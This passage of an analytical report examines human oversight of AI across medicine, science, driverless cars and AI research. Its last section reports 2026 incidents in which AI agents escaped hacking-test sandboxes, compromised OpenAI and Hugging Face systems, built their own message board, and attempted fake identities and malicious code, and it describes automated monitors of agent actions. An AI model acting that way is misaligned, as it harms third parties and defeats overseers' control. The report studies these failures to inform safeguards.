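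Amodei is right that better drugs would speed up their own trials, but the gain is limited when doctors have to wait for a disease to progress. For example, a trial that needs 500 patients, enrols 20 a month and follows each for two years takes about four years. If the drug were twice as effective, the trial would need only a quarter as many patients, because the number needed falls with the square of the effect. Enrolment would then take about six months instead of 25, but the follow-up would still take two years, so the trial would last two and a half years.

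The Covid-19 vaccines show how quickly a product can be authorised when the wait for trial results is short. In 2020 Pfizer and BioNTech went from the published genome of the virus to an emergency authorisation in the United States in 11 months, including three weeks for the FDA's final review. The companies enrolled more than 43,000 people and then had to wait until 170 of them had fallen ill, which took only a few months because the disease was spreading so fast. Trials of a drug meant to slow Alzheimer's disease can't produce evidence that quickly.

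Amodei's proposals mostly concern the evidence regulators ask for. AI predictions could replace some toxicology tests on animals and reduce the number of doses a trial has to compare. Synthetic control arms, in which existing data stand in for some or all of the untreated patients, would let trials recruit fewer people. Surrogate endpoints, which are early signs, such as a blood marker, that are supposed to predict a later outcome, would shorten the follow-up. Amodei suggests that agencies set standards now for accepting such methods, so that they can adopt the methods quickly once they work. That seems sensible, since an agency would not have to accept a method that failed to meet its standard.

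Surrogate endpoints save the most time on slow diseases, but they can mislead. Doctors expected two heart drugs to prevent deaths because the drugs reliably suppressed irregular heartbeats. When researchers tested them in the late 1980s, patients taking the drugs died more often.

The case for less scepticism also depends on drug candidates proposed by AI being better than today's. Suppose a trial passes 80% of drugs that work and 5% of those that don't. If one candidate in ten works, 64% of the drugs that pass are effective, and if half of them work, 94% are. Better candidates would therefore justify less testing, but regulators can find this out only by testing a good number of them as thoroughly as they test drugs now.

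A surge of drug candidates would still strain the agencies. If reviewers are busy 80% of the time, 30% more applications would exceed their capacity, and the queue would keep growing. User fees help because each application brings in money for more reviewers. But fees can't increase the number of patients with a rare disease, so competing trials may run short of participants before the agencies run short of staff.

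### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah lets some AI systems start treating patients under close review, which it then loosens in stages. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive state rules for a company for a limited time. In January 2026 it agreed to do so for Doctronic, whose chatbot renews existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about their medical history and checks a national pharmacy database. It then recommends the renewal or passes the patient to a doctor. It may not start new prescriptions, change a treatment or handle controlled substances.

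Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a plan in which doctors check the AI's decisions before they take effect for the first 250 patients, and afterwards for the next 1,000. The pilot covers 191 drugs, so the first stage averages little more than one patient per drug. It can therefore reveal faults in how the chatbot interviews patients, but hardly any that are specific to one drug.

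Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months, when a doctor still reviewed every case. They work out as follows for every 100 requests:

| The AI's decision | The reviewing doctor's opinion | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 66 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 6 |
| Pass to a doctor | Agreed | 19 |
| Pass to a doctor | Thought this overcautious | 9 |

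A second doctor thought most of the six doubtful renewals were fine, leaving about two in 100 that neither doctor would approve on the information available. But the second doctor reviewed only the cases the first had queried, so this step could raise the rate of agreement but not lower it. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and they relied on information the AI had collected, so they might have had no way to notice if it failed to ask about a symptom. The sample was small, and the state has begun an independent review.

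The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported after about three months that nobody had told the office of a serious incident. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, though the office thinks the safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely. There was no robust evidence of benefits yet. At seven months the pilot was still in its first phase, with a doctor approving everything, so these results don't show how much time patients would save without the doctor, or how many would be harmed.

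Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that difficulty in getting prescriptions accounts for about 30% of the problem. If that share applies to deaths, it would mean 37,500 a year. But it includes people who can't afford their medicine, and an instant renewal won't help them pay for it. A fair test of instant renewals would measure whether patients go fewer days without medicine.

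In a letter dated 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the pilot agreement only after it was made. It asked the state to suspend the programme, arguing that a renewal is also an occasion to look for side effects and adjust doses. Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill, which addressed the immediate worry but not the objection to the later phases. In the second phase, according to Fierce Healthcare, the company will check 10% of cases, so about nine in ten mistaken renewals would reach the patient without a doctor seeing them.

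The state also considered a stricter safeguard, requiring access to the patient's electronic record from an in-person doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compared the advantages of this access with the information clinicians normally have when they renew a prescription, which is the right baseline. A requirement that ordinary telehealth doctors don't meet might make the AI safer than they are, but it would also exclude patients who have no regular doctor, who may need the service most.

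Utah's agreement with Nolla Health goes further, because Nolla's AI writes new prescriptions. Patients with mild to moderate acne upload photographs of their face and answer questions about their health, and the AI picks a topical treatment. Anything stronger goes to a clinician. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review:

- for the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out;
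- up to the 500th patient, physicians review the prescriptions afterwards;
- from then on, they check a weekly sample.

Nolla's medical adviser described the stages slightly differently in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, with about 500 further patients in the middle stage. The pilot began on 5 October, and two months is barely long enough for an acne cream to work, so any evidence on outcomes will come later.

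If none of the first 100 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without serious harm, the upper limit is 0.6%. That may be good enough for acne creams, since most of their side effects clear up when the patient stops using them, but it would be poor evidence for a heart drug. A patient count is also a weak reason to relax review unless the company has to show a low error rate too.

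Utah seems to have learned from the first pilot. Michelle Mello of Stanford had noted that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for harm. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) bars Nolla from disclaiming such liability, and KSL reports that members of the medical licensing board helped develop the new pilot. The state is also expanding the experiment with three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026).

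### Which checks should count

In November 2026 Utah published a draft law that tries to define a real review. As Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains, "meaningful review" would mean that a licensed clinician evaluates the particular output for the particular patient before it reaches them, and has the authority to change or reject it. Five practices would not qualify:

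- spot-checking some outputs and letting the rest through;
- reviewing an output once the patient already has it;
- making sure that the software worked or the paperwork is filled in, and nothing more;
- letting an output take effect by default unless a clinician objects;
- giving a clinician too heavy a caseload, or too little time or information, to judge each output.

This definition is much stricter than the European Union's Article 14, which can accept a person on the loop. The last item also addresses reviewers who have too many outputs to check, a problem most oversight rules ignore, although an inspector would still have to decide how many are too many. Both of Utah's pilots would fail the definition once they left their first stage, and could then continue only under a temporary agreement with the state. The draft would therefore allow autonomous treatment under regular audit.

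The draft would also make whoever controls an autonomous system liable for malpractice, as a doctor is. For systems that only advise, it would presume that a clinician who followed a wrong output met the standard of care, unless a reasonable clinician would have caught the error. Juries would decide what a reasonable clinician would have caught, and experiments suggest that an AI's involvement affects their judgment. In a Brown University study that Nonalgorithmic describes, 652 adults judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. The share siding with the patient was 56% when no AI was involved and 73% when an AI had flagged the bleed. In a later study, about 75% sided against a radiologist who read the scan only after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. Fear of a lawsuit may therefore push radiologists to read scans twice, which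 takes longer even if it doesn't help the patient.

A national commission on AI in healthcare, set up by Britain's medicines regulator, reported on 10 September 2026. According to *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), a commentary from ai@cam at the University of Cambridge, the commission wants everyone who supplies or uses an AI system to share responsibility for its safety throughout its life, not just until approval. ai@cam itself warns that a human in the loop can become a formality.

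The commission compared medical AI to a learner driver. The comparison suits Utah's approach, since a learner drives under supervision before driving alone. It works less well after the driving test, because a company can replace the model behind a medical service overnight, whereas a driver stays much the same. A faulty update can also harm many more people than one bad driver, because it reaches every patient at once. A licence for an AI system would therefore need to lapse, or at least require a new test, whenever the system changed substantially.

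### After approval

Recall records suggest that some AI medical devices need attention after they reach the market. The FDA clears most of them because they resemble an existing device, usually without a new clinical trial. Branden Lee and colleagues examined 950 authorised AI devices in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 and found that companhad recalled 60 of them, in 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and they were concentrated among devices that lacked clinical validation. A recall often means a software correction rather than a withdrawal, so these figures don't measure how many patients were harmed. But the early recalls suggest that more testing before release would have caught some of the faults.

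The other 890 devices may be sound, or they may have faults that nobody has checked closely enough to find. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. Yesil's conclusion that oversight ends once the software goes live is too strong, because researchers may not have reported arrangements that existed. Still, hospitals that monitor their tools would have good reason to mention it, so the lack of reports is some evidence that formal oversight was missing.

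Doctors who work with AI may also become worse at working without it. In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish endoscopy centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps. They looked only at colonoscopies that doctors performed without the tool. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced the tool and in 22.4% in the three months after.

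If AI caused that fall, it is a serious problem for human oversight requirements, which depend on people being able to judge cases themselves. But the centres also performed many more colonoscopies in the later period, about 1,380 against 795, so the doctors may have been hurried or tired. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it before it was introduced. Since AI is supposed to increase detection, this suggests that the patients or the workload also changed. Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a fifth of their ability. The result is enough to justify regular practice without AI, which is a small burden, but not to give a firm estimate of how fast skills fade.

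### Causes that the records cannot separate

The evidence on drugs has the same problem. The FDA gives its fastest reviews to drugs for serious diseases. These drugs tend to be more powerful and more dangerous than others, so comparing quick and slow approvals partly means comparing different kinds of drug. Comparing the years before and after 1992 avoids that problem but adds another, because medical science and the diseases companies chose to work on changed over the same period.

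Approval records also leave out drugs that companies never submitted. A strict regulator discourages some companies from developing useful drugs and others from trying to sell useless ones. Studies of review times may therefore underestimate both the harm from delay and the benefit of having a review at all.

Random assignment would separate some of these causes, as it did in the Swedish mammography trial. Utah could randomly assign prescriptions to be reviewed either beforehand or afterwards, then compare errors, waiting times and patients' health. To distinguish reliably between a 1% and a 2% rate of serious errors, each group would need about 2,300 patients. Together, that is roughly nine times as many as Nolla will treat in its first two stages. Several states running the same trial could reach that number sooner, and patients would wait no longer than they do under the present stages.

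## Evidence from science, engineering and AI research

The regulator's final decision takes up about a tenth of the time needed to develop a drug, and trials and other tests take up most of the rest. Scientists and engineers who use AI may similarly have to wait for a person to check their work, or for an experiment, a computer or a repair. Loosening review rules shortens only the wait for human review.

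### More hypotheses than experiments

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection.

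Checking the AI's output also takes time. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 89% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. A quarter of seven hours is under two hours, so for many of them checking uses up only part of the gain. These figures are the scientists' own estimates, collected by a company that sells AI. Hall adds that the researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

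Usage records give a rough idea of how often scientists check AI answers. *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. After about a third of requests, the scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its answer, and they did so more often when the request needed more expertise. They may have checked some of the other answers outside the chat.

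A growing backlog of untested ideas need not slow discovery. Suppose a laboratory can test 20 hypotheses a year and one in ten of its ideas is true. If it picks at random, it finds two true ones a year whether it has 40 ideas or 400. If AI can rank the ideas so that three in ten of those tested are true, the laboratory finds six with the same equipment. More ideas are useful mainly to a laboratory that can tell which are promising. Codreanu and colleagues report that scientists' work has shifted towards safer questions.

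Relaxing human review would not help this laboratory much, because it is short of experiments. More automation might help, but James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that researchers can so far automate some chemistry experiments but little else, that animal work is much harder to automate, and that automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive.

### Proofs that a computer can check

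Mathematics is different because a computer can do most of the checking. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best answer to certain hard problems. In late November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog that the proofs of both results came with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

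A Lean user writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small part of the program, the kernel, then checks whether every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. Lean rejects the proof if any step is invalid. It makes no difference how long the proof is, whether any person can follow it, or whether its author is trying to mislead.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. An AI that defined "circuit" too narrowly could prove an easy theorem that only looked like VP ≠ VNP, and Lean would accept it. A reader has to examine the definitions and confirm that the proof adds no assumptions. These checks usually take far less time than reading the whole proof.

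AI can save people much of the work of verifying a proof by writing it in a form that a computer can check. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, that relied on long computer calculations. Twelve referees spent years on it and reported in 2003 that they were 99% certain it was right but couldn't verify all the calculations. Hales then led a project to write a formal proof, which a computer could check, and finished in 2014. Most of that effort went into writing the formal proof, which AI can now do.

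By the earlier break-even rule, a proof checker is worth using at almost any error rate, because it catches almost every error, rejects almost no correct proof and costs little to run. It can't judge whether a theorem matters or explain why it is true, and mathematicians will still want to read the important proofs. But they can do that after the checker has confirmed the result, so nobody has to wait for them.

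A laboratory result can't be checked against axioms that people chose and wrote down, as a proof can, because nobody has a complete list of the rules by which a living cell works. If an AI predicts that a protein will block an infection, someone has to make the protein and test it in a living system. Asking a second AI is quicker, but *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) argues that agreement among AI models is not independent verification. The models may have learned the same mistake from the same papers.

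Software falls between the two. Programmers can prove that code meets a precise specification, but this used to take so much work that few tried. In 2009 a team in Australia finished proving that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, behaved as specified, after roughly 20 person-years of work. AI that writes proofs should greatly reduce that work. It will help most where someone can write down what the program must do, as with encryption or memory protection, and least where requirements are hard to specify, such as "give safe medical advice".

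### Too many papers for the moderators

At arXiv, the website where researchers post papers before peer review, human review is the bottleneck. Volunteer moderators check whether each submission is suitable but don't referee it. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, nearly twice as many as two years earlier. Those submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers.

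On 1 October arXiv responded by limiting each person to two submissions per month, which it described as a stopgap while it improved its procedures. Rejected papers count towards the limit, and nobody may have more than three submissions active at once. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). A per-person limit doesn't prevent growth that comes from more people submitting, or from co-authors taking turns to submit. October's total might have been higher without the cap, but one month's figures aren't enough to tell.

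Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties how much science enters the record to how much time moderators have. This is a fair description, since the policy delays an author's fifth paper regardless of its quality. But without the cap, the same moderators would have faced a growing queue or checked papers less thoroughly.

The FDA handled a similar shortage by charging companies fees and hiring reviewers. Posting on arXiv is free, so each extra paper brings work but no money to pay for it. A small charge for papers beyond two a month might be better than a fixed limit, although it would favour well-funded researchers. The harm from the present cap is probably modest, since authors can post elsewhere or wait a month.

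### Flaws that AI finds and people fix

Delays can be dangerous in computer security. In 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing to find flaws in widely used software with its model Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the model found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first weeks, and the bottleneck moved from finding flaws to fixing them.

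Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of software flaws its AI has found. In November, according to *Infosecurity Magazine*, the security company VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% were marked as fixed. The true share may be higher because maintainers don't always announce repairs, and many of the reports may have been recent.

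The ledger doesn't show how much of the wait is for human review. A maintainer has to confirm that the flaw is real, write a fix, test that it doesn't break anything else and release it. Users then have to install it. AI can help with the first few steps, but many maintainers are volunteers, and a report that an AI writes in minutes may take them a day to handle. Meanwhile, attackers with a similar model can find the same flaw.

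Skipping review can also do great damage. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals and airports. Releasing the update to a few thousand machines first would have revealed the fault early and delayed most users by only hours. Gradual release would be a better rule for urgent repairs than either instant release or a long approval process.

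FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that the coding company Cognition released in October 2026, offers some evidence on whether AI-written changes to software are good enough to accept. It grades each change on whether a project's maintainer would merge it into the shared code. This is a stricter standard than passing tests, since a maintainer may also reject a change that nobody else could understand or extend. In Anthropic's November comparison, its model Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1%.

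If about half of an AI's code changes shouldn't be merged, review is easy to justify. A reviewer who catches 80% of the bad changes and rejects no good ones is worth paying for if an average bad change costs at least two and a half times as much as a review. A company's everyday changes are probably easier than the benchmark's, so the AI's error rate on them should be lower. Even so, the benchmark score is weak evidence for merging AI-written code without review.

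A second AI can do some of this reading. An automated reviewer now examines every proposed code change at Anthropic. The company ran it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. This is useful, especially since the company's engineers had missed those bugs, but the tool would still have missed about two thirds. Anthropic describes the code as its engineers' work, and the catch rate could be lower for code that Claude wrote.

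### Taking the driver out of the car

Driverless cars show how a company can withdraw human supervision in steps. California requires separate permits to test cars with a safety driver, to test them without one and to offer them to the public. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, tested for years with safety drivers. In 2020 it opened a service without them to the public in part of Phoenix, then expanded city by city. Remote staff can advise a car when its software can't determine how to proceed, but the software still does the driving.

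The fatal Uber crash showed that safety drivers are a weak safeguard against a car that rarely fails. Supervised testing also could not practically have established how often the cars kill people. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. American drivers then killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles, so the fleet would need to drive 275 million miles. That would take a hundred cars 12 and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

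Less serious crashes are more common, so evidence on them accumulates faster. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 85% fewer that caused serious injuries. By the company's count, its cars had driven 96 million miles by June 2025, with 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

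Waymo produced these comparisons itself, and the figures for serious injuries are based on few crashes. It is also hard to compare its cars with humans driving on similar roads, because the company chooses where and in what conditions its cars drive. But a 2024 study of insurance claims by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re had a similar result. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Reasonable corrections are unlikely to remove a difference this large. These findings apply only to Waymo's cars.

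In 2017 Kalra and David Groves, also of RAND, simulated 500 possible futures. They compared allowing driverless cars on the road when they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In the long run, waiting never led to fewer deaths, and in some futures it led to more than half a million additional deaths. This is because early cars save some people straight away and keep improving afterwards.

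The possible public reaction to a bad crash weakens the argument for introducing driverless cars early. Suppose 40,000 people a year die on American roads and driverless cars do a quarter of the driving. Cars that are 10% safer than human drivers would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, or 10,000 over a ten-year wait for cars that are 90% safer. The better cars would prevent 9,000 a year, so if an early disaster turned the public against the technology and delayed them by just over a year, the whole gain from starting early would be lost.

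In October 2023, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, partly because officials said the company had withheld information, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in 2024. Waymo, another robotaxi company, kept operating. When regulators can suspend one company's permits, a crash is less likely to hold up the whole industry.

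This kind of staged withdrawal works because crashes are visible, human drivers provide a baseline, and each failure hurts a limited number of people. A frontier model that helps design its successor meets none of these conditions. The RAND argument is therefore a strong reason not to demand perfection from driverless cars, but it barely applies to such a model.

### How much AI research AI already leads

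AI companies are also withdrawing people from parts of their own research. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Claude's share of code contributions was over 90% in September, according to the company's October securities filing. A typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it doesn't account for the code's quality.

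Writing code is only part of research, so Anthropic also estimated how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces the measure. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method:

- Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, messages and documents for July 2026.
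- It sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail.
- Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each type of task.
- A separate copy of Claude rated each on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

Claude "leads" work when it can do most of a task from a general instruction while people only supervise. It led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work was fully autonomous, but Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of it.

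The jump from 1% to 26% may exaggerate how abruptly the work changed. A task moved into the "leads" category once Claude did most of it, so a small increase in Claude's share could reclassify the whole task. Claude also rated its own role, and a second copy of the same model isn't an independent judge. The increase is much more certain than its size, at least until outside raters check a sample of a few hundred tasks to find out how far the ratings are off.

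People review very little of what the agents do. In August, an automated monitor examined more than a billion agent decisions before they took effect and blocked about 0.002%, or some 20,000. Another system checks completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. People read roughly the 50 with the highest priority, or one in 2,000. This review can hardly be slowing Anthropic's research, but its value depends almost entirely on whether the AI prioritizes the right 50.

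Code review slows Anthropic down. The company calls it a new bottleneck, and says its staff also have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue.

All this has sped up progress by less than the code figures suggest. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny summarises the estimate in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

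In March, 130 of Anthropic's research staff estimated how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with using no AI, and the median estimate was four times as much. By Amdahl's law, if a third of the old research cycle didn't speed up at all and the rest went four times as fast, the overall pace of research would double. That third could be waiting for experiments to run, deciding what to try next or reviewing the results. There are no published figures for how long each of these takes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much faster research would go with less human review.

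Estimates differ on how much more productive staff must become to double the overall pace of AI progress. Anthropic estimated that it would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that staff working about five times as fast would be enough. If Redwood is right, staff time limits AI research much more than Anthropic's estimate implies, so a rule that takes up staff time would also cause more delay.

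### Choosing the next experiment

Many researchers expected people to remain necessary because of their research taste, the ability to choose good problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well people and models design experiments and draw conclusions on eight new problems in AI research, such as choosing training data. To separate judgement from programming skill, it had each person or model describe experiments in words, and the same coding agent carried them out for everyone.

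Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single powerful chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. A model's score is the computing time that attempt needed divided by the time the model needed to reach the same result. For example, a model that takes 10 hours to match a result that took the expert 20 scores 2.

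Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The 95% confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37, so the model could be only slightly more efficient than the best experts or more than four times as efficient. Among leading models, the score has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The quality of the final results has improved more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months over the period with no recent acceleration. Models have become much quicker at reaching an expert's level, but their results haven't improved beyond that level as quickly. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with quick feedback and clear scores, which research on large models often lacks, and TasteVal doesn't cover the choice of problem.

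Anthropic has tested Claude's judgement on its own researchers' work. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of cases. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

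Together, these rates mean the model would beat the researcher more than half the time only if the researcher had gone wrong in over two thirds of decisions, which seems unlikely for a good researcher. A person and a model together would do better than either alone if there were a way to tell which of them was right.

### People as research partners

Weston and Foerster (2025), writing for Meta's AI research laboratory, argue in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* that AI companies should train AI to do research with people instead of trying to remove people as soon as possible. This collaboration would run from choosing the problem to analysing the errors. Weston and Foerster claim that such "co-improvement" would be faster and safer than AI that improves itself alone.

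If that is right, human oversight need not slow research. A human partner who helped design an experiment already understands it when the results arrive. People and AI also have different strengths, and a person can notice early that a system is pursuing the wrong goal. These are good reasons, but Weston and Foerster offer no experiment comparing a human-AI team with an AI working alone.

The available evidence supports the claim for some kinds of work. The 2024 meta-analysis of people working with AI found that adding a person tends to help where people are better at the task than the AI. People still seem to be better at much of ordinary research. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested six leading models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, according to its *Our latest work*. On research tasks the models tended to stop at their first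 attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

The evidence points the other way when the goal is fixed and the score is clear. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and the scoring method, but the agents designed every experiment. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, a problem a human partner might have raised earlier.

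A human partner can also slow down a fast model by replying slowly. At its rate, Opus 5.5 would need about 17 hours of computing to reach a result that takes the best expert 40. If it had to discuss each experiment beforehand with someone who took two hours to reply, a dozen experiments would use up the 23 hours saved. The team would still save computing time, which may matter more to a company short of chips.

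Jaffe and Sherburn's set-up could test co-improvement directly. They barred their experts from using AI to design experiments, so they compared people alone with models alone. Adding experts who work with Opus 5.5 would show whether the team reaches a given score sooner than the model alone, measured in both computing time and days. The answer may change quickly. Weston and Foerster themselves expect AI to overtake people in more and more parts of research, and each time it does, the argument that partnership is faster weakens.

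The claim about safety could hold for longer, since a person who takes part in the work knows more about it than one who reads a summary. But a partner isn't an independent reviewer, because someone who has spent a month on an idea with an AI wants it to succeed and may have absorbed the AI's assumptions. A company that relies on research partners for oversight would still need somebody outside the project to check the results.

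## Incidents and safety reviews: what oversight has caught and missed

In experiments, people who check medical AI catch between a fifth and two thirds of its mistakes. Nobody can give such a figure for loss of control, because it hasn't happened yet. The evidence on how likely it is, and on how much human oversight helps, comes from a few incidents in 2026, decisions that AI companies changed after testing, and outside reviews of the companies' safety claims.

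### Agents that got out

AI companies measure how well a model can hack by giving it hacking tasks in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. They reduce its safeguards first, because testers learn little about a model's abilities if it refuses to hack. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of the sandbox during such a test. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. They also compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, though nobody had told them to target it. Researchers later discovered that the agents had built their own message board, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

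OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler counts six affected runs among the 141,006 Anthropic reviewed.

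That search missed a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found it in August, in a batch of transcripts they had overlooked, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. The incident dated from January, so it had gone unnoticed for about seven months. In the meantime, METR had carried out a pilot review of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR could not have asked Anthropic about the incident during that review, because Anthropic had not yet found it.

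Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This offers some reassurance that such cases are rare, although a Claude model was checking the conduct of other Claude models.

All four incidents happened because somebody had misconfigured the test environment, leaving Claude online. An outside partner had built the tests, and Claude's instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access. The UK's AI Security Institute, by contrast, deliberately gave models internet access during its own hacking tests and documented 19 actions it hadn't sanctioned, Axios reports. These included attempts to create fake online identities and to slip malicious code into a public software project. Most came from Anthropic's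 Claude Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

A rule that applies only after a model's release would have prevented none of this. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have stopped the Hugging Face incident, but the test required weaker ones. More testing before release therefore means more hours in which a capable model runs with reduced safeguards. Because oversight requirements can themselves create this risk, any rule that requires dangerous-capability tests should also set a standard for the sandbox.

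By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. It isn't clear that the AI Act applies to the tests in which these agents escaped. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web. If they are right, Europe's strongest enforcement powers don't apply at that stage.

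### What the extra oversight cost

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. The pause covered the latest models OpenAI intended to release. The company held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

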